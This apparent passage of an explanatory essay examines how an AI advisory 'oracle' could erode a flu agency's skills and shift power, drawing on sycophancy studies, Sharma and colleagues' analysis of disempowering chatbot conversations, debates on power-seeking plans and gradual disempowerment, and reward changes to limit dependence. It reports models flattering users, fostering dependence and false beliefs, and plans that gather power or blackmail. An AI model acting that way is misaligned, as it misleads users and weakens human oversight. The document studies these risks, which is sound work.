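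The staff lose something more important when they can no longer tell a sound plan from a bad one, or get through a winter without the oracle. This doesn't necessarily give anyone else power over them. If the agency runs its own copy of a freely available model, nobody outside the agency gains from the staff's loss of skill.

Power passes to the oracle's owner when the agency would lose too much by refusing the owner's terms. If the oracle's plans in the illustration had stayed at 12%, their advantage over the staff's own plans would have grown from 2 points to 6, and the owner could have charged about three times as much for the same plan. The owner could also make the oracle favour one vaccine supplier. Power can pass to the owner even if the staff lose no skill, for example if the owner holds the only usable copy of the hospital data. It could also pass to the oracle itself if the agency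 carries out whatever the oracle proposes and nobody, including the owner, reviews the proposals.

A reward can weaken the staff's judgement without anyone intending it. Suppose the panel gives 8 points to a finished plan and 7 to one that shows its workings and leaves some decisions to the staff. Training favours the finished plan, so the staff get less practice at making decisions. This happens even under myopic training, where the oracle gains nothing from being needed next year, because the panel prefers the kind of answer that causes dependence.

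A reward that counts return visits or contract renewals favours dependence directly, since a client who can't cope alone will keep coming back. A company can also favour dependence without changing the reward, by keeping whichever version of its oracle has the most loyal customers. Who ends up with power depends more on contracts, ownership and law than on the reward. But a reward can still favour plans that transfer power, for instance if the panel likes a plan that lets the oracle's owner place the vaccine orders because it saves the staff work.

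### How users rate answers that weaken their judgement

People seem to prefer some kinds of advice that make their judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

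The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them. People whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than people whose actions it disapproved of. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

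A reward based on those ratings would favour the chatbot that left people less willing to repair their relationships. Telling people that an AI wrote the advice didn't protect them. In another of the experiments, participants rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

The experiments are less reliable for estimating the size of the effect in ordinary use. They had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of disapproval. They also measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, and someone who wants to use a chatbot again may still be able to do without it.

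Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

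Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent the model's wording unchanged, and came back for the next message, up to a hundred times in one conversation. In other conversations, people asked the model whether to shower or eat first.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when a user had sent a message written by the model and regretted it, but above average when a user had clearly adopted a false belief. Users therefore gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm, but not when they had missed it. Asking for ratings later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant, should help with regretted messages. It would do less for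 false beliefs, because most users who adopted one still held it at the end of the conversation.

Developers do not usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that learns from people's choices between answers. They had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, they generated 32 answers and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not much change the share that took over the user's judgement. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the reward still did little to discourage such answers, even when alternatives were available.

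Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so the rated ones may be unusual. The study's data also treated each conversation separately, with no way to track a person over months. Both studies support the claim that ratings can reward dependence, but neither measured whether people lost skills, so they don't show how quickly the skills of a staff like the flu agency's would decline.

### Why strong plans might gather power

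In the cases so far, the oracle's influence grows because of what its readers like. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that plans for very hard goals tend to gather power anyway, whoever proposes them. It is a LessWrong dialogue that Raemon paraphrased from a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth.

Wentworth argues that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, because money, laboratories and authority help with almost any hard task. Most would also rely on something that chooses its actions for their results, because that is a simple and effective way to reach a goal. Human values are complicated, so most ways of acquiring resources would conflict with them. An oracle that merely picks a plan likely to work would therefore tend to pick a harmful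 one, even if it had no goals of its own.

A plan for the flu agency to end flu in the region might give one office control over schools, pharmacies and hospital records. Each of these powers would make the plan more likely to succeed, and the office would probably keep them after the flu was gone.

Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected that the argument has the same form if you replace "cure cancer" with "beat a grandmaster at chess", but its conclusion is then plainly false. He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It probably does, because readers can use a proof without giving anyone control of anything. Ngo accepted that the argument might hold for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer or founding a large company should be classed with the dangerous tasks.

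Other commenters answered that chess programs are safe because they can choose only chess moves, whereas a general planner told to make victory as likely as possible might also consider blackmailing the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that a system with strong aims of its own could do such things, but asked whether the first system able to cure cancer would have to be like that. The argument does not settle this, because it is about how many plans of each kind exist, while training determines which of them an oracle finds first.

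The form of the answer also affects how easily it could gather power. One commenter compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the answer must be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a mixture that gathered power would have to contain something like tiny robots, which are far more complicated than a drug. If the answer is a computer program running on a server, it needs a good deal of power just to reach the patients. The agency could apply this by asking which of five vaccines to order instead of asking for a general programme to end flu. The narrower question would give up some of the oracle's value, as limiting an oracle to low-bandwidth answers does.

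Another commenter doubted that the rarity of good plans matters much if people can recognise them. Measured in information, finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 yes-or-no answers, and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33. A critic replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours and one in a hundred million is good, finding the first good one would take about 100,000 years. The commenter answered that judges can also say which of two bad plans is better, and training can follow those comparisons towards a good one. Most training on human preferences works this way. But it relies on judges comparing plans correctly, and a staff that has lost 40% of its ability to check plans will make worse comparisons.

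Nate Soares, another participant, gave a reason why an oracle's plans might create dependence even if nothing rewards the oracle for doing so. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. Suppose each week of a 20-week winter can go in one of three ways. A plan covering every sequence would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, branches. The oracle must therefore propose either putting some other decision-maker in charge during the winter or consulting the oracle again each week with new figures. Either way, most of the danger comes from whatever makes the weekly decisions, and calling the system an oracle does little to reduce that danger.

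The agency can partly avoid this problem, because a few good rules can replace billions of branches. For example, a plan might include a rule that hospitals open a reserve ward whenever admissions pass a certain number. The commenters discussed a similar question, whether a perfect book could teach a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. They came to agree that a book of memorised moves would fail, but did not settle how much a book could achieve by teaching better concepts. The answer affects how dependent the agency becomes, because staff who have learned from an oracle how to handle a bad winter don't need to consult it during one.

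### From one agency to a whole society

An agency that depends too much on its oracle can get help from another agency. This becomes harder if most institutions also depend too much on oracles. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, even without a sudden leap in AI abilities or a system that tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

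Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that needs its citizens to work and pay taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that reason weakens, and so does people's ability to push back. Losses in one area then lead to losses in the others. For example, people with less money have less political influence.

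Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could start with advisers instead of independent agents. People will first compete with teams of people who use AI assistants. If those teams work faster, their output could win in the market even if it reflects their members' values less well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this conclusion is too strong. Even if people earned no wages, some would still receive income from the companies and land they owned, and governments could tax any income that AI systems received. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on a warning. The post therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people unless AI systems are working against human interests. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-behaved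 AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly behaved AI.

Supporters of the argument reply with a simple model of two competing groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that people stay in charge. The first AI has more options, so the first group should win, and its people may no longer be in charge afterwards. Critics answer that both groups might survive, and that owners can let an AI make every decision while keeping the profits and the right to replace it. That answer is convincing, but less so where owners can no longer tell whether the AI still serves them.

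The hope for truthful advisers also depends on people wanting them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the adviser that agreed with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recognises this problem in its best case for the other side, in which companies sell subtly flattering assistants and most customers choose ones that play down the danger. Leaders who know their own power is at stake may be more careful than someone asking about a quarrel, but an oracle rewarded for approval would have little incentive to tell them they rely on it too much.

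Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that the theory leaves out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss leads to further losses, and nothing pushes the other way. Jedlička points out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the process could stall, split or reverse. Nurses might strike against the flu oracle, or voters might elect someone who promises to remove it. He offers his historical comparisons as a guide to what is possible, not as a forecast.

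Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the decline must continue to the end, but it works best against changes that people notice and can still undo. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate because they are less efficient than AI, their abilities then fade, and resistance becomes steadily harder. If the flu agency's staff went on strike in the first year, managers could go back to the old way of planning, but by the tenth year nobody would know how. The post also questions whether institutions today serve people as well as the theory assumes. If an agency already ignores the public, handing its planning to an oracle may harm the public less than the theory implies.

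### Changing the reward to limit dependence

The agency could compare each plan with a fixed record of what the staff could do before they used the oracle, instead of with what they can do now. In the illustration, this would show a problem as soon as the oracle's plans fell below a 10% cut. Small yearly losses would also add up to a loss large enough for the panel to measure.

But the old record becomes less relevant as viruses and hospitals change. Skills might also fade because experienced staff retire, so the agency would need to compare itself with a similar one that doesn't use an oracle. A reward based on ten years of results would have to be divided among about 520 weekly answers, and it would give the oracle a reason to influence the final measurement, which is the main weakness of hindsight reward. A safer method is to have a judge estimate in advance how much each answer is likely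 to weaken the staff's skills, and to use the long comparison to correct those estimates.

Another option is to have people who don't use the oracle rate its answers. They have no habit of relying on it and no wish for it to agree with them. The Reddit community that disagreed with the models about half the time was a panel of this kind. However, outsiders know less about the agency and may not notice that its staff have stopped doing their own calculations. They would also miss any loss that builds up across answers if they rate one answer at a time. Outsiders may be hard to find if everyone in the country uses the same model at home.

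The agency could also test the staff without the oracle, for example by asking them each autumn to find planted flaws in a plan and to write a plan of their own. This is the most direct way to find out whether their skills are fading. A counterfactual oracle provides some of these tests automatically, because the staff have to manage without its answer whenever an erasure occurs. Erasures are rare, though, so the agency would need to schedule more tests.

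Such tests miss skills that nobody thought to include, and they detect a loss only after it has begun. They also don't show whether power is passing to the owner. Making the test score part of the reward would encourage the oracle to coach the staff for the test, which would be useful only if they learned to find ordinary flaws and not just the planted ones. The agency could avoid this by using the score only to decide when to cut back on the oracle's help.

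A more ambitious change is to reward the oracle for answers that people can check. The developers could secretly put an error into half of the oracle's plans, ask the staff which plans are sound, and reward the oracle for the share of the staff's verdicts that are correct. A plan with clear reasoning would then score better than one the staff had to take on trust. The prover-verifier experiments at OpenAI suggest that this kind of training can make solutions easier for people to check, at least in school mathematics.

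However, the planted errors may be easier to find than the oracle's real ones. Staff who can follow a plan may be unable to write one, in the same way that many people can follow a proof they could never have found. The reward would also penalize good plans that are hard to explain, like the odd school timetable. And it could produce answers that only appear to involve the reader, such as ones that end every paragraph by asking what the staff think.

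Finally, the agency could deduct points from the oracle's reward for each further consultation a plan will need. Suppose one plan would cut admissions by 15% but need 20 more consultations, while another would cut them by 13% and need two. If the oracle earns one point per percentage point cut and loses 0.2 per consultation, the first plan scores 11 and the second 12.6, so training favours the plan that staff can run with less help. The second plan scores higher whenever the deduction is more than about 0.11 points per consultation.

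An oracle could avoid the penalty by proposing that a contractor or another program make the weekly decisions, which would leave the agency just as dependent on something else. The penalty should therefore apply to any outside decision-maker the plan requires, and to any lasting powers the plan hands over. Even then, the penalty would discourage some worthwhile consultations. If a new strain appears in January, the staff should consult the oracle again, and a plan that ruled this out would be worse.

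All five changes deal mainly with lost skill. None of them would stop an owner from raising the price or favouring a supplier, because the owner makes those decisions outside training. The agency needs ordinary protections against that, such as a second supplier, its own copy of the data and the right to leave the contract.

### When dependence is worth its price

Keeping every skill would also be a mistake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-behaved and more capable AI could do great harm. If the oracle's plans prevent a thousand hospital admissions a year that the staff's plans would not, using the staff's plans just to preserve their skills would lead to some of those admissions.

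The agency can compare the oracle's yearly benefit with the expected harm from being unable to manage without it. Suppose the oracle prevents 1,000 hospital admissions a year but fails badly in one winter out of 20, and that an unskilled staff would then allow 10,000 extra admissions. The expected harm is 500 admissions a year, so depending on the oracle is worthwhile. If it failed in one winter out of five, the expected harm would be 2,000 admissions a year, and the agency would be better off without it.

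A middle option is often better than either extreme. Suppose a small team that keeps its skills could limit the damage in a bad winter to 2,000 admissions instead of 10,000. With one failure in 20 winters, the team would prevent an average of 400 admissions a year. It would be worth keeping if the same money spent elsewhere could prevent only 100.

Dependence does the least harm when failures are obvious, mistakes are easy to reverse and another supplier is available, as with GPS. Depending on an oracle for flu plans is riskier, because a bad plan may look fine until the winter is over. Judging whether the dependence is worthwhile also requires knowing how often the oracle fails, and staff who can't check its plans will tend to underestimate this. The agency should therefore prioritize preserving its staff's ability to find flaws in plans over their ability to write them, even if the oracle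 is much better at both.
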